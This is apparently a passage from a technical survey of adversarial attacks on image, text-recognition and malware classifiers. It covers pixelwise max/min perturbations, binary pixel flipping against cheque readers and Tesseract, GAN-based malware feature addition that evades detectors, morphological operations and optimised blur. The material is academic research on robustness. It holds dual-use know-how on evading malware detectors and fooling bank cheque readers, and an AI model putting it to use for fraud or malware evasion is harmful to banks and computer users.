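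Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, compared noise that could brighten or darken pixels with noise that could only darken them. Darkening alone is equivalent to taking the minimum of the image and a pattern computed separately for each image. They attacked a network that reads lines of printed Chinese, with full access to it, and confined the noise to the shape of a watermark, with changes of up to 0.2. In each of 158 lines they tried to turn one character into a similar-looking one that reverses the meaning, such as "left" into "right". Noise in both directions produced the intended text in 60.8% of the lines. When they discarded every step that would have brightened a pixel, the rate was 52.5%.

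The loss was modest partly because white paper cannot get any whiter, so the restriction mainly affects the letters. The loss could be larger on a photograph, where most pixels can get lighter or darker.

### Black-and-white images

In a binary image, every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). The maximum of two such images is the logical OR, which makes a pixel white if it is white in either image. The minimum is the logical AND, which makes a pixel white only if it is white in both. On a page of black text, OR can only erase ink and AND can only add it. An attacker who can use both operations can reach any binary image by taking the OR with one pattern and then the AND with another.

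An early attack on greyscale digits, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), is close to an OR. It computes how each pixel affects every class score and looks for pixels that, when brightened, raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the combined score of the others. It sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the scores and repeats. The result is the pixelwise maximum of the original image and a black-and-white mask specific to that image. A separate version darkens pixels, and *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced one that does not require choosing between brightening and darkening in advance.

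With no limit on the number of pixels changed, Papernot and colleagues could make the network classify a digit of any class as any other class. They also ran the attack on an empty image, where taking the maximum reproduces the pattern. For the target classes 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pattern was recognisable as the target digit. A network that classifies a recognisable 3 as a 3 is correct, so an attack that adds bright pixels needs a limit on how many it may add.

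Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, studied systems that convert a scan to black and white before reading it, as cheque readers typically do. Small noise has no effect on them, because the conversion rounds it away. Their attack, SCAR, needs only the system's confidence scores. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Flip each pixel in turn and record how far the confidence in the true label falls.
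2. Keep the flip that causes the largest fall.
3. Repeat until the label changes or the number of flips reaches the budget.

This leaves isolated specks that a reader would notice, so SCAR flips only boundary pixels, which have at least one neighbour of the opposite colour among the eight around them. To save queries, it first tests the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and the pixels that scored well in the previous round. If one of them lowers the confidence by at least 0.1, SCAR flips it without testing the rest. The budget was a fifth of the average number of foreground pixels per character.

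The basic version changed a network's answer on 80% of binary MNIST digits with at most seven flips out of 784 pixels. SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries, and both versions succeeded on nearly all digits. Balkanski and colleagues also attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader, with 100 printed four-letter words. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract read a different English word. One flipped pixel was enough for about half of the words. A rival attack, which starts from heavy random noise and removes as much of it as possible, had the highest success rate on Tesseract.

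Cheques are harder to attack because two independent models read the amount, one in figures and one in words, and the system flags the cheque if they disagree. Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply major US banks. They first lowered both models' confidence in the true amount, then chose the wrong amount that both models rated most likely and raised their confidence in it. This worked on 19 of 111 cheques. In one case, the system read $401 as $701. Among the cheques that the system misread with high confidence, the attack flipped on average about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, in scans about 1,000 pixels wide. The attack needed more than 10,000 queries per cheque, which a bank could notice.

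SCAR flips pixels in both directions, so it is neither an OR nor an AND, and its success rates do not show how well an attacker could do by only adding or only erasing ink. However, if no set of up to k flips changes the answer, no OR or AND that changes up to k pixels will change it either.

Balkanski and colleagues proved that very robust classifiers exist in principle, though these need not be accurate at reading digits. For binary images with d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier for which at least one image in every class withstands d/4 − √(2d log m)/2 flips. For 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, this is about 166 flips, but the guarantee covers only the most robust image in each class. For random images and two classes, they proved that a classifier can withstand at least √d/8 flips on average, which is only 3.5 flips at this size.

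### Malware features that an attacker can only add

Attacks on malware detectors are the clearest case of a pure OR. Many detectors describe a program by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a particular Windows function. A malware author can add unneeded calls, but removing an existing call may break the program, so features can change only from 0 to 1.

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) builds this rule into an attack by using a maximum. A generator network takes the program's features m and random numbers, and outputs a value o between 0 and 1 for every feature. Rounding these values gives a list o' of features to add, and the altered program has the features m OR o'. Rounding blocks the gradient, so during training Hu and Tan use max(m, o) with the unrounded values. They note that no gradient passes where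 m is already 1. This vanishing gradient, described above, does no harm here because the attacker cannot change those features.

The attacker knows which features the detector uses but not how it works, so a second network learns to imitate the detector's answers and provides the gradient for the generator. Hu and Tan tested six types of detector on 160 features. The detectors recognised between 92% and 96% of the test malware before the attack and at most 0.2% afterwards. When the attacker and the detector were trained on different programs, the best detector still caught only about 2%. The training objective has no penalty for adding features, so these figures apply to an attacker who can add any number of them. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) uses the same two formulas with an additional detector.

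Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, wrote the rule as a reachable set:

S(x) = {x̄ : x AND x̄ = x}

The set of allowed versions of a program contains every feature list that keeps all the original features. For example, a program with features (1, 0, 0) has four versions: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each absent feature doubles the number of versions, so with the 22,761 features in the paper's data, there are too many to try them all. Two of the paper's four attacks run PGD on values between 0 and 1, round the result and combine it with the original features by OR. One rounds at a fixed threshold, and the other uses a random threshold for each feature.

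An ordinary neural network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware and 99.7% of the malware altered by three of the four attacks. Adversarial training with random rounding cut the share missed to 5.9–7.0% under all four. The retrained network still missed 35.0% of malware altered by an older attack from another group. It also flagged 11.8% of harmless programs as malware, up from 8.2%.

Malware authors change features in only one direction because changes in the other could break the program. Attacks on images can be similarly limited by the physical method used, since ink only darkens paper and a projector only brightens a scene. However, a projector's light adds to the light already there, so it also brightens pixels that a maximum would leave unchanged.

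### Bright pixels in training images

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, used an exact maximum before a model exists. They wanted to publish photographs that people can view but that are useless for training a classifier. For each class they drew a random mask Δ of zeros and ones, and changed every image of that class by

x' = (1 − Δ) · x + Δ · x_max

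where x_max is the highest possible value. The formula sets the masked values to full brightness and leaves the others alone, which is the same as max(x, Δ · x_max). A network trained on these images learns to recognise the mask instead of the object, and fails on ordinary photographs without masks.

At the weakest setting, a mask changed on average 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on the altered images reached at most 40% accuracy on unaltered ones, compared with more than 70% after normal training. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from more than 50% to less than 30%, although the network classified up to 90% of its altered training images correctly. The masks still worked when Evtimov and colleagues added noise to the training images or distorted them heavily. They acknowledge that their baseline networks were much less accurate than the best of the time, but they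 trained all networks in the same way. Making the masks required no gradients, because it was enough for the images in a class to share one pattern.

They also tested visible watermarks shaped like handwritten digits. Inside the watermark, each pixel value moves a fraction α of the way towards white, x' = x + α(1 − x). This can only brighten the image, but it is the same as taking a maximum only when α = 1. With α = 0.5, for example, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.6 and a value of 0.8 becomes 0.9, whereas a maximum that raised 0.2 to 0.6 would leave 0.8 unchanged.

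### Watermarks and underpainting on text

Taking the minimum suits printed text. Pixel values are close to 1 for paper and close to 0 for black ink, so a minimum with a light grey pattern darkens the paper and leaves the letters unchanged.

*Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses such a pattern to stop software from copying text out of screenshots. The method optimises one small square tile with values between 1 − ε and 1, and repeats it across the page behind the letters. A mask keeps the original values of pixels that belong to letters, and all other pixels take the value of the tile. For black text on white paper, this equals min(x, m), where x is the original image and m is the tiled pattern. Masking and the minimum give different results when the text is lighter than the tile, because the minimum would darken the text, or when the background is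 darker than the tile, because masking would brighten the background.

The mask also avoids the gradient problem. Deng and colleagues start from an all-white tile, which is the identity pattern on white paper. The pattern and the image are equal there, so the minimum has no well-defined derivative. The mask formula sets the background to the tile's value, so the gradient always reaches the tile.

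Deng and colleagues target the text detector, the part of a reading system that estimates whether each pixel belongs to text. They adjust the tile to push these estimates towards zero, averaging over batches of text images. They also make the detector's internal activations for the page resemble those for the bare background, so that the tile depends less on one particular detector. During the search, they randomly resize the text and then the finished page. They report that the tile hid text of different sizes, colours and languages, that it worked for any portion of the page a copier might capture, and that it also worked against several off-the-shelf reading systems.

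*FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) combines a minimum with ordinary noise. It first places a grey watermark of value 0.682 behind the text. For black text on white paper, this is exactly the minimum of the image and a pattern that is 0.682 inside the watermark and 1 elsewhere. It then adds noise of either sign inside the watermark, up to 0.2 in the gradient-based version. This noise can brighten the letters, so the finished image is no longer a minimum of the original and a pattern.

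The text reader had read every test image correctly, but a plain watermark with no optimised noise cut its accuracy to 6.6% for text in Courier, a thin typeface, and to between 53% and 77% for four other typefaces. In the Chinese experiment described above, Chen and Xu put a plain watermark in the centre of every image, which requires no knowledge of the model, and it caused errors in 37.9% of lines. FAWA uses the model to choose the position. It first computes ordinary adversarial noise and then covers the largest region that this noise changed. In either case, a plain watermark causes arbitrary mistakes, so an attacker who wants a particular wrong text still has to optimise.

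With optimised noise, FAWA produced the intended text in every test image. The same attack also always succeeded without a watermark, but adding one reduced the mean squared noise by 60% and the number of rounds by 78% on average. Chen, Sun and Xu attribute this to the lower contrast between the text and its background. The watermark's grey may also help because noise can lighten or darken grey pixels but can only darken white ones.

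The noise figure cannot include the watermark. Darkening 1% of an image from white to that grey adds about 66 to the mean squared error on the 0–255 scale, but the reported errors were between 2.8 and 12.7 when the gradient-based attack replaced single letters in watermarked images. FAWA therefore needs a smaller amount of optimised noise than an attack on a clean page, but changes the page more overall.

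## Taking the maximum or minimum over a neighbourhood

A maximum can also compare each pixel with its neighbours instead of with an outside pattern. Dilation replaces every pixel with the largest value in a small window around it, and erosion replaces it with the smallest:

dilation: x'ᵢ = max { xⱼ : j in W(i) }

erosion: x'ᵢ = min { xⱼ : j in W(i) }

Here W(i) is the window centred on pixel i. In mathematical morphology, the branch of image processing that studies these operations, the window is called a structuring element. Common shapes are squares, discs, crosses and lines.

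Dilation is the pointwise maximum of an image and shifted copies of itself. It uses only values already nearby, so it cannot put a bright mark on a photograph of a blank wall, whereas a maximum with an outside pattern can. Repeating a dilation also has a further effect, unlike taking the maximum with the same pattern again, which changes nothing. A second dilation with a three-pixel window spreads the bright areas by another pixel, so the two together give the same result as one dilation with a five-pixel window.

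### How edges and strokes change

Suppose a row of four pixels has the values (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), and the window covers a pixel and its two neighbours, with the end values repeated beyond the row. The second pixel has a neighbour of 0.8, so dilation gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The third has a neighbour of 0.2, so erosion gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8). Both operations move the edge by one pixel and leave the pixels away from it unchanged.

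The affected pixel changes by 0.6, the full contrast of the edge. This is about 19 times the L∞ budget of 8/255, so a pixel budget suits dilation no better than it suits blur. Window size is a more natural limit, although its effect depends on resolution. A 3×3 window widens a three-pixel stroke by two thirds but a 30-pixel stroke by only 7%.

Dilation thickens the white digits of MNIST and thins black print, and erosion does the opposite. Details narrower than the window can disappear. Erosion erases the thin line in (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), leaving (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and dilation can close the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2010) thickened and thinned characters at random to produce training data. It allowed ten windows of up to 5×5 for dilation but only the six smallest for erosion, to avoid erasing thin characters.

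Dilation can create new colours when applied to the red, green and blue channels separately. Where a red area of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) meets a blue area of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), dilation produces a purple fringe of (0.9, 0.1, 0.9).

These windows are flat, meaning they only determine which neighbours are included. *Learning Grayscale Mathematical Morphology with Smooth Morphological Layers* (Hermary, Tochon and colleagues, 2022) also describes windows that hold a number for each position. Dilation adds this number to the corresponding pixel value before taking the maximum. With such a window, an attacker could change uniform areas too. For example, a window that contains only the centre, with the number 0.1, brightens the whole picture by 0.1.

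### Every blur lies between the erosion and the dilation

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its window, using weights wⱼ that are never negative and sum to one. Let lo and hi be the smallest and largest values in the window. Since wⱼ is not negative, wⱼ·xⱼ lies between wⱼ·lo and wⱼ·hi. Adding these up over the window, with weights that sum to one, gives

lo ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ·xⱼ ≤ hi

The erosion equals lo at this pixel and the dilation equals hi, so every blur over the same window gives a value between them. For example, the plain three-pixel average turns the row above into (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8).

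The erosion and the dilation therefore bound a box around the image. It resembles the L∞ box, but its width varies from zero in uniform areas to the full contrast at edges. If a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in this box, no blur with the same window can change the answer.

The box contains images that no single kernel produces, so a classifier that fails somewhere in the box may still classify every blurred image correctly. A kernel can reproduce the dilated row above by putting all its weight on the right-hand neighbour, which shifts the row one pixel to the left. But no kernel can match the dilation of the thin line, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). To make the first pixel 0.8, a kernel must put all its weight on the right-hand neighbour, which makes the middle pixel 0.2. For one-pixel black and white stripes, the box contains every possible picture, so no useful classifier could give the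 same answer for all of it.

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its window, also stays inside the box. It removes the thin line but leaves the four-pixel row unchanged, whereas averaging softens the edge.

An opening is an erosion followed by a dilation with the same symmetric window. The erosion deletes small bright details and moves the remaining edges, and the dilation moves those edges back. A closing applies the two steps in the opposite order and fills narrow dark gaps. An opening never brightens a pixel and a closing never darkens one. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) lists the corresponding relations for sets of inputs, where dilating a set means adding every point within distance ε of it.

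### Searching for a window

A 3×3 window that keeps its centre can include or omit each of the other eight pixels, which gives 2⁸ = 256 windows. Dilation and erosion with these windows produce at most 511 different images, counting the unchanged image once, so an attacker can try them all without using gradients. A 5×5 window has 2²⁴ versions, or about 16.8 million, so the attacker would have to limit the search to a few shapes, such as discs, or use gradients.

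The attacker has far more freedom if the window and the operation can vary from pixel to pixel. Each pixel can then take any value in its neighbourhood. For a linear model, the best choice is the largest value where the gradient is positive and the smallest where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, except that each pixel is bounded by the minimum (erosion) and maximum (dilation) of its neighbourhood instead of by ±ε around its original value.

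Suppose the gradient for the four-pixel row is (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1). Dilating the whole row raises the loss by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and eroding it raises the loss by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Choosing between dilation and erosion at each pixel gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8) and raises the loss by 0.30. The large gradient at the first pixel adds nothing, because that pixel and its neighbour have the same value. The result has stripes instead of a clean edge, so it no longer looks like a thicker or thinner stroke. To keep strokes plausible, the attacker would have to use the same window across a whole region or let it vary only gradually.

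In a black-and-white image, an attacker who chooses between the maximum and minimum over a 3×3 window at each pixel can flip any pixel that has a neighbour of the opposite colour. The SCAR attack of Balkanski and colleagues follows nearly the same rule, but it updates the boundary after every flip, so it can move an edge by more than one pixel.

Balkanski and colleagues tested flipping individual pixels in an image of the word "idle". Most flips made the text reader Tesseract more confident in the correct word. Most of the pixels whose flips sharply reduced its confidence had a neighbour with the same effect. This is only one word, but it suggests that thickening or thinning all the letters would mix changes that help the attack with changes that hurt it, and that changing a short stretch of one edge could work better.

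### Smooth approximations

A true maximum passes the gradient only to the largest value in the window. As Mondal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Morphological Network*, each update then changes only one entry of the window. They use the log-sum-exp formula instead, the smooth maximum described earlier for two values:

x'ᵢ = log( Σⱼ e^(k(xⱼ + bⱼ)) ) / k

Here bⱼ is the window's number at position j, and k has the same role as before. The derivative with respect to bⱼ is the share of position j in the sum:

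∂x'ᵢ/∂bⱼ = e^(k(xⱼ + bⱼ)) / Σₗ e^(k(xₗ + bₗ))

For the second pixel of the row, with k = 10 and every b set to zero, the formula gives 0.8005. The bright neighbour receives 99.5% of the gradient, and the other two positions about 0.25% each.

The formula also brightens uniform areas, by log(n)/k for a window of n pixels, or 0.11 for three pixels and k = 10. An attack could therefore seem to succeed because of brightening that a true dilation would not cause. Dividing the sum by n before taking the logarithm removes this effect but also lowers the second pixel to 0.69.

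Masci, Angulo and Schmidhuber (2012), in *A Learning Framework for Morphological Operators using Counter-Harmonic Mean*, use a formula that covers blur, dilation and erosion:

x'ᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ·xⱼ^(p+1) / Σⱼ wⱼ·xⱼ^p

At p = 0 this is an ordinary weighted average. As p increases, the brightest pixels dominate and the result approaches a dilation. As p decreases below zero, the result approaches an erosion. With equal weights, the second pixel of the row is 0.20 at p = −10, 0.27 at −1, 0.40 at 0, 0.60 at 1 and 0.80 at 10. The result is always a weighted average of the values in the window, so uniform areas don't change and the image stays inside the box.

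If D stands for the denominator, the derivatives are

∂x'ᵢ/∂wⱼ = xⱼ^p · (xⱼ − x'ᵢ) / D

∂x'ᵢ/∂p = Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼ^p · log(xⱼ) · (xⱼ − x'ᵢ) / D

An attack can start from the identity, a window with all its weight at the centre. The derivative with respect to p is zero there, because the only pixel with any weight equals x'ᵢ. The derivative with respect to a neighbour's weight is nonzero if the neighbour differs from the centre, so the window widens first and p begins to affect the output afterwards.

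When p is negative, the formula fails at black pixels because it divides by zero. *Going beyond p-convolutions to learn grayscale morphological operators* (Kirszenberg, Tochon and colleagues, 2021) therefore rescales every image to values between 1 and 2 before applying it. The paper also proposes weights of the form e^(αxⱼ), which need no rescaling. *Deep Morphological Neural Networks* (2019) says that the counter-harmonic formula is exact only for infinite p and can be highly inaccurate in practice, whereas Kirszenberg and colleagues consider values of p above 10 or below −10 sufficient. As with patterns, a final test with the true operation makes it unnecessary to settle this disagreement.

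Researchers developed these formulas for networks that learn filters, and their experiments show that gradients can recover a window. Kirszenberg and colleagues applied dilations and erosions with six known 7×7 windows to 60,000 MNIST digits, then trained a single layer to reproduce the results. The counter-harmonic layer learned the right operation, but its windows were hollow in the middle. Two newer layers recovered the windows accurately. An attack on a classifier would probably be harder, because its loss is one number per image, while these layers were trained with a target value for every pixel.

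### Evidence from attacks

There seems to be no published attack that searches for the dilation or erosion most likely to make a trained image classifier fail. Some papers use these terms for other kinds of attack:

- *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) perturbs the pixels about which a segmentation model is least confident, then spreads the perturbation to more stable pixels.
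- *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Inland Water Body Segmentation* (2025) erodes a third of the training masks and dilates another third. These masks are the labels, and the changes imitate the mistakes of human annotators.
- *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (2024) does erode images, but it uses the erosion to plant a hidden trigger during training.

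The remaining evidence comes from random or fixed changes to images. Swingler's *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* calls images changed in this way degraded, and reserves "adversarial" for images designed to fool a particular model. A model that copes with degraded images may still fail when an attacker chooses the window. Swingler's suite applies 14 operators at 30 levels to photographs, but none of the operators is a dilation or an erosion.

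### Stroke thickness in handwritten digits

Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Morpho-MNIST*, thicken and thin handwritten digits. At 28×28 pixels, even the smallest window would change a stroke too abruptly, so they first enlarge each digit to 112×112 and convert it to black and white. They estimate the stroke's thickness from the distance between its centre line and its edges, dilate or erode the digit with a disc whose radius is proportional to this thickness, and shrink the result to the original size. The standard settings make strokes about 100% thicker or 70% thinner. Castro and colleagues judged that most of the altered digits looked very plausible.

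They also trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, only on digits with strokes thinner than three pixels. The network was markedly more uncertain about digits with strokes thicker than roughly five pixels, but its uncertainty rose gradually and was a weak signal that a digit was unlike the training data. Their accuracy tests used local swellings and fractures instead of thickness, so they don't show whether the network also made more errors on thicker strokes.

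*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) extends the method to set strokes to a chosen thickness, which would give an attacker a single number to search over. The search could work well if a model had learned to associate thickness with particular digits. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) deliberately builds this association into its training data, where digits from 0 to 4 are thin and digits from 5 to 9 are thick. Thickness is random in its test data.

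### Graded tests on documents

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RoDLA*, measured how both operations affect 12 models that were trained only on clean pages to locate titles, paragraphs, tables and figures. The benchmark uses erosion to imitate bleeding ink and dilation to imitate a defect called ink-holdout, with elliptical windows of 3, 7 and 11 pixels. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 for perfect detection.

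On pages from scientific articles, the 12 models scored an average of 93.2 without changes, 86.6 with erosion and 84.2 with dilation. Motion blur with kernels of up to 15 pixels reduced the average to about 46, although the settings are not matched in strength. The size of the drop also varied widely between models. Dilation lowered DocSegTr's score from 90.4 to 68.9, but the benchmark's own model fell only from 96.0 to 91.6.

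Dilation may have done more damage because it thins black print, and a large window can erase narrow strokes entirely. The effect could be much greater on software that reads text, since a model can locate a paragraph even if its letters are illegible. The benchmark is designed to measure average performance, so an attacker who chose the operation and window separately for each page could do more damage than these scores indicate.

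## Blur

The blurred versions of an image lie between its erosion and its dilation, and cameras produce many of them without any attacker. Writing the weighted average in terms of offsets from each pixel gives

x'(i) = Σ k(d) · x(i + d)

The sum runs over every offset d in the window. In a row of pixels, d = −1 is the left neighbour, d = 0 the pixel itself and d = 1 the right neighbour. The weights k(d) form the kernel, and as before they are never negative and sum to one. Engineers call this operation convolution, although the strict definition uses x(i − d), which only mirrors the kernel.

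Blurring the earlier four-pixel row (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) with the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) gives (0.2, 0.35, 0.65, 0.8). The second pixel, for example, becomes 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35. The largest change is 0.15, nearly five times the common L∞ budget of 8/255, but the edge looks only slightly softer.

### Common kernels

A Gaussian kernel gives the most weight to the centre pixel and less to pixels farther away. Its weights are proportional to e^(−|d|²/2σ²), where |d| is the distance from the centre and σ sets the strength of the blur. Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to one.

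Motion blur occurs when the camera or an object moves while the shutter is open. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes its kernel as a line with a given length and angle, in which every pixel has the same weight. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the simplest case, a horizontal line of 15 to 34 pixels. Defocus blur spreads each point of the scene over a disc, so its kernel has equal weights inside a circle and zeros outside.

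An unsteady hand moves a camera along an irregular path. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) adapts a model in which the camera's velocity changes randomly at every step, with an occasional jerk. It shortens the path to imitate a brief exposure, then uses the path as the blur kernel. This still simplifies real camera shake, for which the kernel varies across the image, as the kernel maps in *Blur2seq* (2025) show.

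If the path leads away from the centre of the window, the kernel shifts the image as well as blurring it. Sayed and Brostow move each kernel's centre of mass to the middle of the window, because otherwise the bounding boxes in the training data no longer line up with the blurred objects. Likewise, without centring, an attack described as blur may succeed partly because it displaces the image.

### What blur can and cannot change

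Any row of pixels is a sum of waves, which are regular alternations of light and dark with different periods. Blurring with a kernel whose weights are non-negative and sum to one averages shifted copies of the image. Shifting a wave doesn't change its contrast, and averaging the shifted copies can't increase it. Such a blur can therefore weaken a wave but not strengthen it, apart from small effects at the image's borders.

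For a symmetric kernel, the contrast of a wave with f cycles per pixel is multiplied by

K(f) = Σ k(d) · cos(2πfd)

With the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), this equals (1 + cos 2πf)/2. A wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps 85% of its contrast, one that repeats every four pixels keeps 50%, and one that repeats every two pixels disappears. The weights of a sharpening filter such as (−1/4, 3/2, −1/4) also sum to one, but the negative weights let it double the contrast of the two-pixel wave.

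K(f) can also be negative. The plain three-pixel average has K = −1/3 for one-pixel stripes, so white stripes (value 1) become 1/3 and black stripes (value 0) become 2/3. The light and dark stripes swap places and lose two thirds of their contrast. A blur can therefore misplace detail, but only detail already in the image.

Blur can only remove information from an image, starting with fine detail, which many networks depend on. No blur kernel can draw stripes on a photograph of a blank wall, whereas an additive attacker with a budget of 8/255 can draw faint ones, with a difference of 16/255 between light and dark. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks biased towards texture are particularly sensitive to blur.

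Blur also removes fine adversarial noise. In *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026), blur smoothed away much of the detail in printed adversarial patterns. *Dithering Defense* (2026) deliberately applies Gaussian blur to weaken additive attacks. Coarser noise is harder to remove. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) reports that one method resists average blur and attributes this to the method's use of low frequencies.

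Software can partly undo a blur by amplifying the waves that remain, but a wave with K = 0 is lost completely. *Privacy Blur* (2025) treats deblurring as an attack on the privacy of blurred photographs and uses gradients to search for the original. Rounding and the shortcuts in common software libraries make the search harder.

### Computing the gradient for a kernel

Let g(i) be the rate at which the loss changes with pixel i of the blurred image. Each kernel weight affects every pixel, at a rate equal to the value of the neighbour that it multiplies, so the chain rule gives

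∂L/∂k(d) = Σᵢ g(i) · x(i + d)

This is the correlation between the loss gradient and the image shifted by d. For a colour image, the sum also runs over the three channels.

Suppose the model is linear and the gradient for the four-pixel row is again (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1). Replacing each pixel with its left-hand neighbour gives the row (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8), whose correlation with the gradient is 0.20. The correlation is 0.08 for the unshifted row and 0.26 for the copy made of right-hand neighbours. The kernel gradient is therefore (0.20, 0.08, 0.26).

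Adding this to the identity kernel (0, 1, 0) with a step size of 1 gives (0.20, 1.08, 0.26), which sums to 1.54. The attacker projects it as in the earlier three-weight example, subtracting the same number τ from every weight and replacing negative results with zero. The number τ must make the remaining weights sum to one:

k(d) ← max(k(d) − τ, 0)

To find τ, the attacker sorts the weights from largest to smallest. For each m, the attacker subtracts one from the sum of the m largest weights and divides the result by m to get a candidate τ. The correct m is the largest for which the m-th weight exceeds the candidate. Here m = 3, so τ = 0.54/3 = 0.18, and the projected kernel is (0.02, 0.90, 0.08).

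Since the model is linear, the gradient stays the same, and each further step moves weight from the centre to the neighbours. The kernel is (0.2, 0, 0.8) after ten steps and (0, 0, 1) after 17. This final kernel is the best one, raising the loss by 0.18, but it shifts the image by one pixel instead of blurring it. An attacker who wants a blur needs another constraint, such as requiring a symmetric kernel with no weight larger than the centre's. The best kernel is then the three-pixel average, which raises the loss by 0.10.

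### One strength, one kernel or one kernel per pixel

The simplest search varies only the strength of a standard blur, such as σ for a Gaussian. The attacker can try a few dozen values without a gradient. A motion kernel has two parameters, length and angle, so trying 35 lengths at 36 angles produces at most 1,260 images. All of these blurs look like ordinary photographic faults.

A 15×15 kernel with freely chosen weights can take shapes that no lens or movement produces. In an ImageNet experiment by Nan and colleagues, the search starts from a uniform 15×15 kernel, with every weight about 0.004, and the budget lets each weight change by up to 0.025. The largest possible weight is about 0.029, so at least 34 pixels must contribute to the average. This budget excludes the unblurred image, and every allowed kernel blurs noticeably.

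Giving every pixel its own kernel removes most of the restrictions. In a greyscale image, the attacker can then reach every picture between the erosion and the dilation. In a colour image, the three channels share a kernel, so a pixel can only take a mixture of the colours around it. The two searches with larger parameter counts also do better on the four-pixel row:

| Search | Weights or settings for a 224×224 image | Largest gain in loss on the row |
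|---|---|---|
| Strength of a symmetric blur, centre weight largest | 1 | 0.10 |
| One free kernel | 225 for a 15×15 window | 0.18 |
| A free kernel for every pixel | 11,289,600 for 15×15 windows | 0.30 |

The last count is 75 times the number of values in an additive noise array. The gain of 0.30 comes from the striped row (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8). Choosing between dilation and erosion at each pixel produces the same row.

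### Can blur produce a chosen answer?

A blurred image is a weighted average of shifted copies of the original. A linear classifier's score for each class on the blurred image is therefore the same weighted average of its scores on the shifted copies. If "dog" scores higher than "cat" on every shifted copy, it also does so on every blurred image. Blurring with a single kernel can therefore make a linear classifier give a wrong answer only if some shift can too.

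The argument also covers untargeted attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of small additive noise to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. That explanation does not carry over to blur, because a network that classifies all the shifted copies correctly but misclassifies their average must respond nonlinearly to the change.

Real networks respond nonlinearly, so a targeted blur may sometimes succeed, but there is little reason to expect it to work for most targets. The image must already contain evidence for the target class, and that evidence must become dominant once the blur removes finer evidence. For example, a network may classify a blurred van as a truck, but it is unlikely to classify it as a mushroom.

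Zhao and Li (2020) note in *Blurring Fools the Network* that they could make their Gaussian-blur attack targeted by changing the label and reversing the search direction. They did not expect this to work, because the Gaussian formula restricts the changes so strongly. They ran only untargeted attacks, and the resulting misclassifications generally had low confidence. In the Gaussian-blur examples in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a model classified a car as a truck and a plane as a bird, in each case a fairly similar class. These results fit the frequency argument, but they don't measure how often targeted blur fails.

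Kernels that vary by pixel, however, can create stripes where neighbouring pixels differ, as in the row above, so a targeted attack is more plausible on a richly textured photograph.

### A motion-blur attack

The most detailed study of optimised blur is by Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. They began with a separate kernel for every pixel. Each kernel's weights sum to one, the centre weight is the largest, and only a limited number of weights can be nonzero. On the four-pixel row, requiring the centre weight to be the largest would reduce the largest gain from 0.30 to 0.15, because a pixel's value could move at most halfway towards its neighbour's.

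This version fooled networks often, but the images looked as if someone had added noise. To obtain plausible motion blur, Guo and colleagues restricted the kernels further. The resulting method, the motion-based adversarial blur attack (ABBA), works as follows:

1. A network called PoolNet finds the most prominent object and separates it from the background.
2. The attacker assigns one movement to the object and another to the background. Each movement has a horizontal and a vertical distance.
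3. The attacker divides both movements into N equal stages and computes a shifted copy of the image for each stage.
4. A weighted sum of the copies gives the blurred image. All pixels in the object share one set of weights, and all pixels in the background share another.
5. The attacker backpropagates the loss to the weights and distances, and updates both.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the network makes a mistake or the attack reaches the limit on rounds.

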